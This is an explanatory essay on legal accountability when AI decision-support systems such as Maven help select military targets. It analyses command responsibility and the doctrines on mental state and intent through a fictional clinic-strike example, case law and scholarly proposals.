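# Keeping human commanders accountable in AI-enabled command systems

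## Orders, command systems and what accountability means

An AI-enabled command system is software that helps a military commander decide what to do and pass the decision on to the forces that will carry it out. These systems nominate targets, draft plans, match weapons to targets and send out tasks. Military headquarters have used computers for decades, but since the late 2010s machine-learning software has taken over some of the work of staff officers, including the search for targets. The international lawyer Khachatryan points out in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that a program has no legal personality and cannot form an intention or stand trial. A human still has to answer for an order that goes wrong, but the software can make it harder to identify who is responsible.

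### How an order travels

An order is an instruction from someone with authority over another person. Unlike advice, it creates a legal duty for that person to carry it out.

A fictional brigade commander gives a one-sentence order to neutralise the enemy air-defence units in one sector. In a headquarters without AI, intelligence officers would look for the radars and launchers, operations officers would decide which to hit first and with what, a legal adviser would review the doubtful targets, and the staff would send each firing unit its own mission. Each step makes the order more specific, and military doctrine is designed to work this way. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, summarises the philosophy the US military teaches as centralised planning, decentralised execution and clear commander's intent. The commander sets the purpose and the limits, and subordinates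 work out the rest.

Now suppose that software does the searching. It takes the order, goes through the sector's sensor data and returns forty nominations (targets or actions that a system or an analyst puts forward for approval). Most are radars and launchers, but one is a clinic. The list goes to an approving officer, whose consent turns a nomination into an order to act. If that officer consents to all forty, a missile battery receives an order to strike the clinic, even though the commander never mentioned a clinic and may never have seen the list.

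Command, control and communications, or C3, means the people, procedures and networks through which a commander decides, gives orders, and follows and corrects their execution. Following and correcting execution matters most here. An order alone travels in one direction, but C3 also carries information back, so the commander can learn that a one-sentence order has become a list of forty strikes and can change or cancel some of them. If that list never reaches the commander, the system has passed on the order, but the commander can't control how it is carried out.

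Replacing staff with software also removes people who can be held accountable. A human subordinate who receives an order becomes answerable for how they carry it out. Nichols notes that an AI agent (a language model with tools and memory that works through a task by itself) does not, and concludes that commanders must own every authority and every risk. Nichols argues from agents run at home as a hobby, not from operations, but the premise that an agent does not become answerable holds for any software. In the example, only one or two people might now have to explain the clinic, instead of several.

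### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The software in the example is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets, plans or actions but does not itself release a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the outputs of these systems into descriptions (this image contains a vehicle), predictions (enemy troops will move here) and prescriptions (take this action).

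An autonomous weapon system does apply force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Sensors compare the surroundings with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The definition includes weapons that don't use AI, such as landmines.

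Blanchard and Bruun observe that a misidentification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to a strike, while one by a decision-support tool does harm only if a human acts on it. Decision support is the milder technology in that respect, but it also enters the targeting process earlier. Blanchard and Bruun use a four-phase model of targeting: set the objectives, identify targets and choose the means, carry out the attack, and assess the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase, while decision-support tools can shape several phases. In the fictional brigade, the decision to strike the clinic had largely taken shape by the time the list existed, so the approving officer came to it late.

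Three further terms describe where a human stands in relation to a particular action:

- Human-in-the-loop: the system cannot act until a human approves that particular action. The clinic stays safe unless the approving officer says yes to it.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts unless a supervising human stops it. The strikes go ahead on a timer, and the officer has until then to notice the clinic.
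- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts, and no human approves the individual action or can stop it. Munitions fly to the sector, circle, and attack whatever matches the profile.

These labels do not correspond exactly to the distinction between decision support and weapons. Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor is still an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC says that almost all of those now in use are supervised by operators who can intervene, with mines the obvious exception. Decision support leaves the action to a human, but the definition does not specify how much of the decision that human makes. If the officer approves all forty nominations with one click, it is doubtful that anyone approved "that particular action" in the clinic's case. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction between the two technologies can blur in practice, and that a user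 who relies too heavily on the software may become a "passive approver" of its recommendations.

### What a fielded system does

The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in every regional and functional command, is the best-documented example. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use computer vision to pick out objects in drone video. People could not keep up with the footage. In an interview in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson gives the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Google supplied early technology and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and built the present platform.

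The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The platform gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other feeds onto one map. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has more now. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. In the same interface, a user can then select a target, compare nearby aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, choose one from a ranked list, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the sequence publicly in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline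 for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Stanley described making a detection as "left click, right click, left click". Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

Commanders can now also use language models to generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The fictional brigade's order, "air-defence units in this sector", is similar because it specifies a category and a place.

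Maven counts as decision support because a human orders the strike. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI is not running the war in the Middle East, contrary to what some viewers of the demonstration had concluded. But Maven also transmits the order, which makes it part of the C3 network, and the recommendation, approval and order are now a few clicks apart on one screen. CSIS judges that the gain in speed does not reduce analytical rigour. Its most striking evidence is about productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly twenty people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than two thousand. That result doesn't show how closely anyone examined each target, and a smaller cell has far fewer people who might notice that a target is a clinic.

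Use of the Maven Smart System is spreading fast. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands that its licence covers (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Its administrative message described Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, which means a company is also part of the chain. In November the Coast Guard included Maven in its updated Force Design plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The system is now used for supply, readiness and budgeting data as well as targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

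Maven's place in the bureaucracy has been less settled. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", a formally approved programme with stable funding, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that in August a Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating its options.

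### What makes an order unlawful

An order to attack can break three basic rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Khachatryan states these rules plainly.

Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If the clinic is simply a clinic, an order to strike it breaks this rule. (Medical facilities also have special protection, which they can lose if the enemy uses them for hostile acts.)

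Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. If the enemy parks a radar truck against the clinic's wall, the truck is a lawful target. Striking it may still be unlawful because of the expected harm to the patients inside.

Under the principle of precautions, those who plan and carry out an attack must take every feasible step to spare civilians. These steps include checking that a building is what the software has labelled it, considering a different weapon or time, and calling off the strike if the facts change.

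Each rule calls for a judgement about one place at one time. The ICRC holds that humans must make that judgement and cannot delegate it to a machine process. In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, it added that the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system.

An order is broadly lawful when the person who gives it has authority over the recipient, it concerns a military duty, and it requires nothing that the law forbids. The brigade commander's order to attack enemy air-defence units is lawful because those units are military objectives. An order to "destroy everything in the sector" would be unlawful. The case is harder when a lawful order at the top leads to an unlawful one at the bottom. The instruction that tells the battery to hit the clinic is a separate order, and the approving officer issued it.

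Whether that second order is unlawful depends partly on what the officer knew. The law assesses an attack on the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake about a building need not be a violation, but a failure to check may well be one. Much therefore depends on what the screen showed and what the officer could have found out by asking. The battery's crew knows even less than the officer. Soldiers may generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, and coordinates alone would not show the crew that it was.

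### Who answers, and to whom

Accountability means being identifiable as responsible, having to explain one's conduct, and facing consequences for it. It takes several forms, which differ in who can demand the explanation and what they can do in response.

Criminal accountability means that a court can send an individual to prison if the prosecutor proves both an act and a state of mind. Under disciplinary accountability, a superior within the armed forces can reprimand an officer, or remove them from command, for carelessness that falls well short of a crime. State accountability means that a country answers internationally for what its forces do, whichever soldier was at fault, and may owe reparation. Political accountability means that ministers and senior commanders answer to legislatures and voters, who can demand explanations, cut budgets and end careers.

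These forms of accountability can produce different results for the same strike. A court might acquit the approving officer because the officer sincerely believed the label on the screen, while the brigade might still relieve that officer for never opening the image. The state might pay the families, and the defence minister might keep the job after a hostile hearing. An accountability gap exists when serious wrongful harm occurs and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. State compensation is worth having, but it neither identifies anyone who made the decision nor closes this gap.

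### Responsible on paper, answerable in practice

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. To be responsible, in this sense, is to owe an answer to other people, including the people under attack. Schwarz adds that the word is also used politically, as a label that nobody feels obliged to explain.

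According to DefenseScoop, Feinberg's March memo promised that the new status for Maven would create "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". Those lines run between Pentagon offices. They would help an investigator find out who tests the software and who pays for it, but not who put a clinic on a target list or why. In its position paper, the ICRC insists that humans remain accountable for their legal judgements, but it leaves the difficulty of actually holding the users of autonomous weapons to account outside the paper's scope, which is fair in a paper about rules for weapons but does not resolve the difficulty.

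The system can easily identify the approving officer by attaching a name to every approval, but it is harder for the officer to explain the decision. To do so, the officer would need to have understood why the software nominated the clinic, had time to doubt it, and had the power to refuse. An officer who had only ninety seconds and a label may truthfully be able to say only that the system flagged a target and nothing looked wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking even against contrary evidence, makes that explanation more likely. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes on the Iran war, worries that approval could become "a mere formality". Amaral is warning of a danger, not reporting how often it occurs, and it remains unclear whether AI played any part in the war's most notorious error, the US strike on a school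 in Minab.

Superiors can still punish an officer in that position, and may find it convenient to do so. But the name on an approval shows only who clicked. The commander may have set the pace that left the officer ninety seconds for each target, even though the only order in the commander's name is lawful.

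## What the law must prove against a commander

Criminal law has two main ways to convict a commander of a crime that other people physically carried out. Ordering liability applies when the commander instructs someone to commit the crime. Command responsibility applies when the commander fails to prevent or punish crimes by forces under the commander's control. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, a 2021 legal factsheet, describes command responsibility as indirect, because the commander's offence is a failure to act. Software complicates both routes because they depend on what particular people knew or intended.

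### Ordering a crime

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. Under Article 25(3)(b) of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, a person is guilty if they order, solicit or induce a crime that is then committed or attempted. To prove ordering, the prosecutor must show that the accused gave the instruction from a position of authority and that the crime, or an attempt at it, followed.

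The prosecutor also has to prove a state of mind. Unless another rule provides otherwise, Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge, with a separate definition for each part of an offence:

- For conduct, the accused must have meant to engage in it.
- For a consequence, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
- For a circumstance, such as the fact that a building is a clinic, the accused must have been aware that it existed.

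In the clinic's case, the crime would be intentionally directing an attack at a medical building that is not a military objective. The brigade commander ordered air-defence units to be neutralised and never saw the list. That order did not call for the crime, and the commander did not know that the software would add a clinic to the list. A prosecutor would need further evidence, such as proof that the commander had read earlier lists full of civilian buildings and then gave the same order again.

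The approving officer is more exposed to criminal liability. By consenting to all forty nominations, the officer ordered the battery to fire at the clinic, and it did. If the officer recognised the building and approved the strike anyway, it makes no difference that a program suggested it, so there is no accountability gap for deliberate crimes. If the officer believed the on-screen label, which read "radar", the case is different. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required mental element, and this mistake does. The text does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges may not believe that an officer honestly made an absurd one. An officer who never opened the image may have broken the rule on precautions and still lack the intent required for a war crime.

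Suspicion is harder to classify. Suppose the officer knows that the software often mislabels buildings but approves the list anyway. Many national systems would call this recklessness. Civil-law lawyers use the term *dolus eventualis* when a person foresees a harmful result as possible and accepts it. Scholars disagree about whether Article 30 covers *dolus eventualis*. The words "will occur" suggest near certainty, but *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) relies on scholarship that holds the article can include it.

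The more nominations an officer approves, the more likely it is that at least one is a mistake. Scharf and Bazzy cite an error margin of up to 10 per cent for Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza by their similarity to Hamas operatives. If one nomination in ten were a civilian building, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such building among forty nominations would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent. (At one in a hundred, it would be about 33 per cent.) An officer who knew the 10 per cent figure and approved everything would be practically certain that the list contained a civilian building, but would think any particular target only 10 per cent likely to be one. A prosecutor could argue that the officer therefore knew that an unlawful strike "will occur". The defence would reply that the charge concerns the particular clinic that was struck, about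 which the officer was honestly mistaken. No court appears to have decided the point. The prosecutor's argument also creates an awkward incentive not to measure error rates, since it will be hard to prove that an officer knew a rate that nobody had measured.

### Failing to control the people who commit one

Command responsibility does not require the commander to have wanted the crime, or even to have known about it. Against a military commander, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires proof that:

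1. the accused was a military commander or effectively acted as one;
2. the accused had effective control over certain forces;
3. those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
4. the crime resulted from the accused's failure to control the forces properly;
5. the accused knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or were about to; and
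6. the accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent and punish subordinates' crimes. The ICRC notes that formal rank is not essential, because the tribunals have looked at who could actually control the subordinates. A militia leader can have effective control without a commission, and a general whose troops no longer obey may lack it.

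"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is unusual in international criminal law. Article 28 applies it only to military commanders and people who effectively act as military commanders. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. This difference matters for the software developers and procurement officials whom some lawyers want to prosecute.

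Causation is less settled. According to the Case Matrix Network, an online resource on international criminal law, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required no causal link between a superior's failure and the crime. The Rome Statute's phrase "as a result of" suggests that the ICC requires some link. The Yugoslavia tribunal also held that a commander who knew a crime was coming and let it happen cannot make up for this by punishing the culprits afterwards.

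Similar rules exist outside the Rome Statute. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report serious violations. Article 86(2) makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures against it when they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen. Rule 153 of the ICRC's study of customary law (state practice that countries accept as legally binding) instead uses the phrase "had reason to know".

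The ICRC considers that these formulas express essentially the same idea, constructive knowledge, which means that a court can treat a commander as knowing what the available information would have revealed. The formulas may still give different results for a commander who had no warning and never asked for any. The ICRC states that a superior who fails to keep informed can be responsible, but that command responsibility is not strict liability because superiors are only required to take steps within their power.

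### Yamashita, Medina and Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops murdered civilians on a huge scale, and one item in the charges alleged more than 25,000 deaths in a single province. American prosecutors did not allege that Yamashita had committed or ordered these murders. They charged him with failing to control his men, and a US military commission convicted him without direct evidence that he knew about the crimes. It could infer his knowledge from how open and widespread they were.

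The ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* reprints the main passages of the 1946 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld the charge. The majority reasoned that the law of war would largely fail to protect civilians if the commander of an invading army could neglect reasonable precautions with impunity. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had spent months destroying Yamashita's communications and organisation, and now condemned him for "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". The majority answered that the commission had taken those difficulties into account. A commander who loses track of what a program is doing could make a similar complaint, but the commander's own side would have created the difficulty by buying the program.

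A court-martial applied a much narrower test to Captain Ernest Medina in 1971. On 16 March 1968, soldiers of his company killed between 150 and 400 or more unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, while Medina had his headquarters about 150 metres from the village. Smidt (2000) recounts the trial in *Yamashita, Medina, and Beyond*. The prosecution argued that Medina knew exactly what was happening and could have stopped it with one radio call. The judge told the panel that a commander must "remain alert and make timely adjustments" after issuing an order, but that criminal guilt required "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act", and presence at the scene was not enough. The panel acquitted him.

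The US Army's own field manual already contained a wider test. The prosecution brief in Medina's case, reproduced by Famous Trials, quotes the manual as saying that a commander is responsible for war crimes if he knows, or should know, of them through reports or other means. In the same brief, the prosecution also accepts that a company commander's general responsibility for his unit becomes criminal only if he knowingly takes part or knowingly fails to intervene.

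The judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba disagreed about how much a commander has to do. Bemba led a Congolese militia whose troops fought in the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. According to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018), the trial judges convicted him under Article 28 of murder, rape and pillaging by those troops. Bemba had responded to reports of the crimes, and the ICC's appeal judgment (2018) lists eight measures that the trial judges considered, including an inquiry, a court-martial, a commission and letters offering to cooperate with outside investigators. The trial judges thought these measures feeble. The inquiry did not pursue reports of rape, and only seven soldiers stood trial, all for pillaging minor items and small sums. The trial judges listed what Bemba could have done instead, such as training and supervising the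 troops properly, giving clearer orders, keeping them away from civilians and dismissing offenders. Bemba's lawyers objected that the judges had compiled this list with hindsight.

The Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. It found that the trial judges had underestimated the difficulties faced by "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country". It also held, in a paragraph reprinted in the blog post *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), that a court cannot fault a commander's measures merely because of shortfalls in how they were carried out. One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the statute's words "all" and "necessary" call for high expectations, and complains that the majority "placed the bar quite low".

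The brigade commander would fare differently under each approach. A tribunal that followed *Yamashita* could ask why the commander, who allowed ninety seconds per target, never found out what was on the lists. Under the instruction in *Medina*, never having seen the lists would be a complete defense. After *Bemba*, the commander could point to a legal review or a software audit as a reasonable measure, even if the reviewers had done it badly.

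### Which rules bind the United States and Israel

| Rule | What the commander must have known | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Knew or should have known (military commanders) | Not a party | Not a party |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion | Signed but never ratified | Not a party |
| Customary Rule 153 | Knew or had reason to know | Binding as custom | Binding as custom |
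| US military code, on the *Medina* instruction | Actual knowledge | Applies to US forces | Does not apply |

The United States and Israel are parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which provide for punishing people who commit or order the most serious violations, known as grave breaches. The Conventions do not mention command responsibility, so it binds both countries mainly through customary law. Both governments signed the Rome Statute in 2000 and announced in 2002 that they would not join. The ICC can still try their nationals for crimes on the territory of a member state, though both governments dispute this.

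Customary law binds a state, but national prosecutors usually rely on national law. Smidt reads the "should have known" test in the US Army manual as a description of what the Army believes custom to be, not as a basis for prosecuting Americans. According to the manual, the United States normally punishes offences as war crimes only when the enemy commits them, and charges its own soldiers under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Article 77 of that code covers people who aid, abet, counsel, command or procure an offence, or who cause it. Smidt takes these words to imply knowing and active participation. An American commander is therefore more likely to face the test that a judge applied to Medina than the one that a US commission applied to Yamashita.

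### Why the clinic may leave nobody guilty

The trials of Yamashita, Medina and Bemba dealt with disputes over what each commander knew or did. Nobody seriously doubted that troops had committed crimes. In the clinic's case, the doubt is about whether the subordinates committed a crime.

Article 28 looks like the natural charge against the brigade commander, who set the pace and relied on the software. The commander held a military command and had effective control over both the approving officer and the battery. The commander could have stopped the strikes, slowed them down or required a second check on every building. If earlier lists had included clinics, there would be a good argument that the commander should have known. But the prosecutor must also name a crime that the commander's forces committed, and there are only a few candidates:

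- The software selected the clinic. But the ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons, and a program cannot have the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires.
- The approving officer ordered the strike, but believed that the building was a radar site.
- The battery's crew fired the missile. They had only coordinates, so they lacked guilty knowledge even before anyone considers a defence of superior orders.

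Under the Rome Statute, the "should have known" standard makes a commander's negligence punishable only when it concerns someone else's crime. If no subordinate committed a crime, even a very careless commander is not liable under that standard. The statute has no equivalent offence of negligently supervising staff who make honest mistakes or a program that performs badly.

A staff without AI could make the same mistake, and the legal result could be the same. But an intelligence officer or analyst may have known the truth or lied about it, and that would be the crime the case otherwise lacks. When software does their work, there is no officer or analyst in that role who could have committed it.

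Other charges narrow the gap. Additional Protocol I refers to a subordinate's "breach", a broader term than a war crime, and to "penal or disciplinary responsibility". An officer who skips a feasible check can breach the rule on precautions without intending to hit civilians, and a superior who tolerated the practice could face discipline. *Duty of commanders*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, says that commanders' legal duties extend beyond the conduct for which the ICC could convict them.

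American military law also has involuntary manslaughter, to which the judge reduced the main charge against Medina. It requires culpable negligence, a serious form of carelessness, whereas murder generally requires intent. Medina was accused of an omission, and the judge required proof that he knew about the killings. The approving officer, by contrast, ordered the strike, so a prosecutor might not have to prove that the officer knew the building was a clinic. The killing would still have to be unlawful, and an officer who had followed the unit's normal procedure would have a strong defence. The charge also fits the approving officer much better than the commander who designed the procedure.

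### The decision to use the system

The United States holds that existing law already assigns responsibility correctly. In a 2019 working paper to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, cited by Scharf and Bazzy, it argued that a commander's duties follow from authority over the whole operation or attack and do not depend on direct control over each action within it. An artillery commander does not control where every fragment lands either. On this view, a court should examine the decision to use a particular system for a particular task with particular checks. If a commander uses software knowing that it cannot tell clinics from radar sites, that decision may itself be criminal, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that a subordinate was guilty.

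This position is strong because it directs attention to a decision that a human made, often with more time and better advice than the approving officer had. It also treats machines and people consistently. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in 2022, imagines a commander with one crewed aircraft and one AI-enabled system, each of which mistakes a school for an enemy command post. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error, nobody is criminally liable in either case. If the commander learns of both errors and sends both systems out again without a remedy, the commander may become liable for what follows. Jenks argues that anyone who accepts the outcome of the first pair of strikes for the pilot but not for the machine should explain why.

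It is difficult to show what the commander could foresee. Jenks notes that the Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, justified holding commanders responsible by saying that their use of AI would be voluntary, intentional and informed. But a system may update its target library after the armed forces have reviewed it, or learn the wrong lesson from an enemy's deception. Designers and testers also set its tolerance for risk before the commander receives it. Speed makes foresight even harder, and in a 2020 US Army exercise, AI cut the time between detecting a threat and launching a response from twenty minutes to twenty seconds.

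In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff argue that "should have known" becomes an impossible standard for commanders of such systems. They would move criminal liability to acquisition officials when the violation was objectively foreseeable during development and review. This is fairer to a commander who received a faulty system certified as sound, but it would do little about one who ran a sound system too fast.

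The pilot and the machine also differ legally. A pilot who knowingly bombs a school commits a crime, and under Article 28 a commander can be held responsible for it even if he only should have known that it was coming. The machine commits no crime, so the prosecutor has to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge. The American position therefore covers deliberate misuse of software well but leaves negligent use mostly outside the law of war crimes. Whether existing law "suffices" depends on whether one thinks negligent use should be a crime.

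### Is the gap any wider than before?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that some strikes by autonomous weapon systems (AWS) would leave nobody to convict, but argues that this is nothing new. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo's 2025 reply, sets out Heller's case. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime. Neither does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. For Heller, an accountability gap created by machines should worry us only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. He expects machines to identify targets more accurately than soldiers do, since machines are free of fear, anger and human cognitive biases. If he is right, they would carry out fewer wrongful strikes, and so leave fewer cases with nobody to blame.

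This account of the legal elements is hard to fault. An honest mistake negates intent whether it comes from a sensor, a tired analyst or a program. The account also helps correct the idea that commanders were routinely held accountable for such errors before AI. Bo herself agrees that there are few criminal cases about the conduct of hostilities.

She replies that the gap exists but is not inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whose study of "mistakes" in war describes how everyone in a targeting process can feel innocent. The targeting specialist thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the intelligence was sound. When civilians die, each person blames another part of the process, and extra layers of software would give them one more part to blame. Bo suspects that the word "mistake" often conceals a systemic failure that armed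 forces could have corrected.

Bo also rejects the comparison of human errors with machine errors. Armed forces do not publish the human error rates the comparison needs, and an accuracy rate from test data may not hold in the next battle. More importantly, most military AI works together with people. Programmers and data labellers build assumptions into the software, which then shapes what the operator sees. The person who makes the final error may have been almost unable to avoid it. In the clinic's case, the officer's mistake was to believe the software, so it would be artificial to ask whether the officer or the software made the mistake.

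Bo also sees a danger that courts will blame the wrong person. She cites research on aviation accidents which found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The approving officer is in a similar position, as the nearest human to an outcome that others largely determined.

Heller describes present law better than Bo does, but Bo argues more convincingly that its results shouldn't be treated as acceptable. Her point about combined errors is especially relevant to decision support, since Heller's argument concerns autonomous weapons. Much of her alternative, however, is a forecast. She expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, such as inadequate supervision, and courts to ask which risks an accused could foresee and understand. To decide causation, courts would also need to ask what the developer or user could foresee, and some systems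 may be too opaque for anyone to answer. When Bo wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system, so there were no judgments to confirm these expectations.

### Software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy think judges can close much of the gap without a new treaty. They propose to treat decision-support software as a "digital subordinate". A commander has duties to train human subordinates, to intervene before they break the law and to discipline them afterwards. For software, training would mean designing and testing the system for compliance with the law, then correcting its errors. Intervention would mean monitoring it and being able to override it. Discipline makes no sense for a program, so it would fall on the responsible humans. Commanders would also have to seek information about the system's performance and could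 not simply accept its recommendations.

The proposal also broadens who counts as a commander. Scharf and Bazzy argue that developers, procurement officers and operators each exercise a kind of command over a different layer of the system. A programmer who sets the threshold at which a person counts as a militant may influence more strikes than any officer in the field. On this view, investigators in the clinic case would examine the approving officer's role and also ask who trained the model on too few pictures of clinics, who accepted it into service despite poor test results, and who allowed ninety seconds per target.

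The proposal is attractive because it would tie liability to influence and give the people best able to improve the system a personal reason to do so. Scharf and Bazzy also hope to remove the reward for ignorance, which the example of the unmeasured error rate illustrates. However, the proposal has serious problems as an interpretation of existing law.

Calling software a subordinate does not solve the most basic problem, which is that the software has committed no crime. Article 28 requires forces that have committed a crime, and a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that these systems are not sentient and do not decide autonomously. A court would have to pretend that the software had a guilty mind or drop that requirement for the subordinate. Dropping it would create a new offence, though perhaps a sensible one, under which a commander could become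 a war criminal through negligence about an accident.

Article 22 of the Rome Statute also requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy, and resolves ambiguity in favour of the accused. A prosecutor might reply that Article 28 concerns a form of liability and does not define a crime. Still, a theory that compares programs with soldiers is close to what Article 22 was written to prevent. Bo cites Alessandra Spadaro's article "A Weapon is No Subordinate", whose title summarises the objection.

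Effective control is a further obstacle to prosecuting developers and procurement officers. A programmer who left the project two years ago cannot stop the strike on the clinic or punish anyone for it. Some contractors may have more control, particularly where a company operates the software during a war. But most would count as civilian superiors at best, so a prosecutor would have to show that they knew or consciously disregarded clear information. The proposal relies heavily on the "should have known" standard, which would not apply to them.

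The causal link is also weak for developers. The testers, the purchasing decision, the commander's settings and the officer's approval all come between the choice of training data and the missile. Even if the ICC required only that poor control increased the risk of the crime, the prosecutor would still need to show how a particular design choice contributed to the target's nomination. If the model has changed since the strike, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what it did. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge these problems and add that development teams often have only partial knowledge of the design, which makes it nearly impossible to predict every outcome. This limited knowledge is a reason to look beyond the individual operator, but it also helps each developer argue that the error was unforeseeable.

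In *Command Responsibility in Military AI Contexts* (2024), Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino find the theoretical basis for extending command responsibility to AI fairly robust, but they raise practical objections. They use psychological research to question whether people can supervise machines as the doctrine assumes, although they do not think this rules the doctrine out. Automation bias makes it hard to set a fair standard for what a commander should have noticed. Courts may excuse almost everyone if they ask what a typical commander would have noticed under time pressure, but they will punish people for ordinary human limits if they ask what an ideally alert commander would have noticed. The fairest person to hold responsible is a commander who had the power to slow the process and chose not to, which requires evidence about that choice.

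Scharf and Bazzy propose accessory liability as a second approach, which treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons and helped coordinate an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed to a group's crimes without carrying them out himself. By analogy, a commander who knowingly deploys a dangerously unreliable system would contribute to the resulting war crimes.

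The analogy does not fit the clinic case. Article 25(3)(d), under which the court convicted Katanga, requires a group of persons acting with a common criminal purpose. The accused must aim to further that purpose or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Katanga's associates intended to attack civilians, whereas the brigade intended to attack radars and the software had no intent. Accessory liability could apply if officers had agreed to kill civilians and used the software as cover, but then there would be human perpetrators, and the software would not need to be treated as one. Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to people who "should have known" that they were enabling a system without proper safeguards, but Article 25(3)(d) does not contain the words "should have known".

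The proposal is more convincing as a plan for legislation. A parliament could create an offence of grossly negligent deployment or supervision of a targeting system, define who owes which duty, and set a lower sentence than for murder. This would give developers and commanders fair warning without requiring anyone to treat a program as if it were a soldier.

### Why not convict without fault?

Under strict criminal liability, the prosecutor would not have to prove a guilty mind, only that the accused used or supplied the system and that unlawful harm followed. Some scholars have proposed this for AI in war, but Scharf and Bazzy reject it, mainly because fault has always been central to the gravest crimes. A war crime conviction brings lasting disgrace and often a long prison sentence. In their view, a conviction should require more than a connection to a bad outcome.

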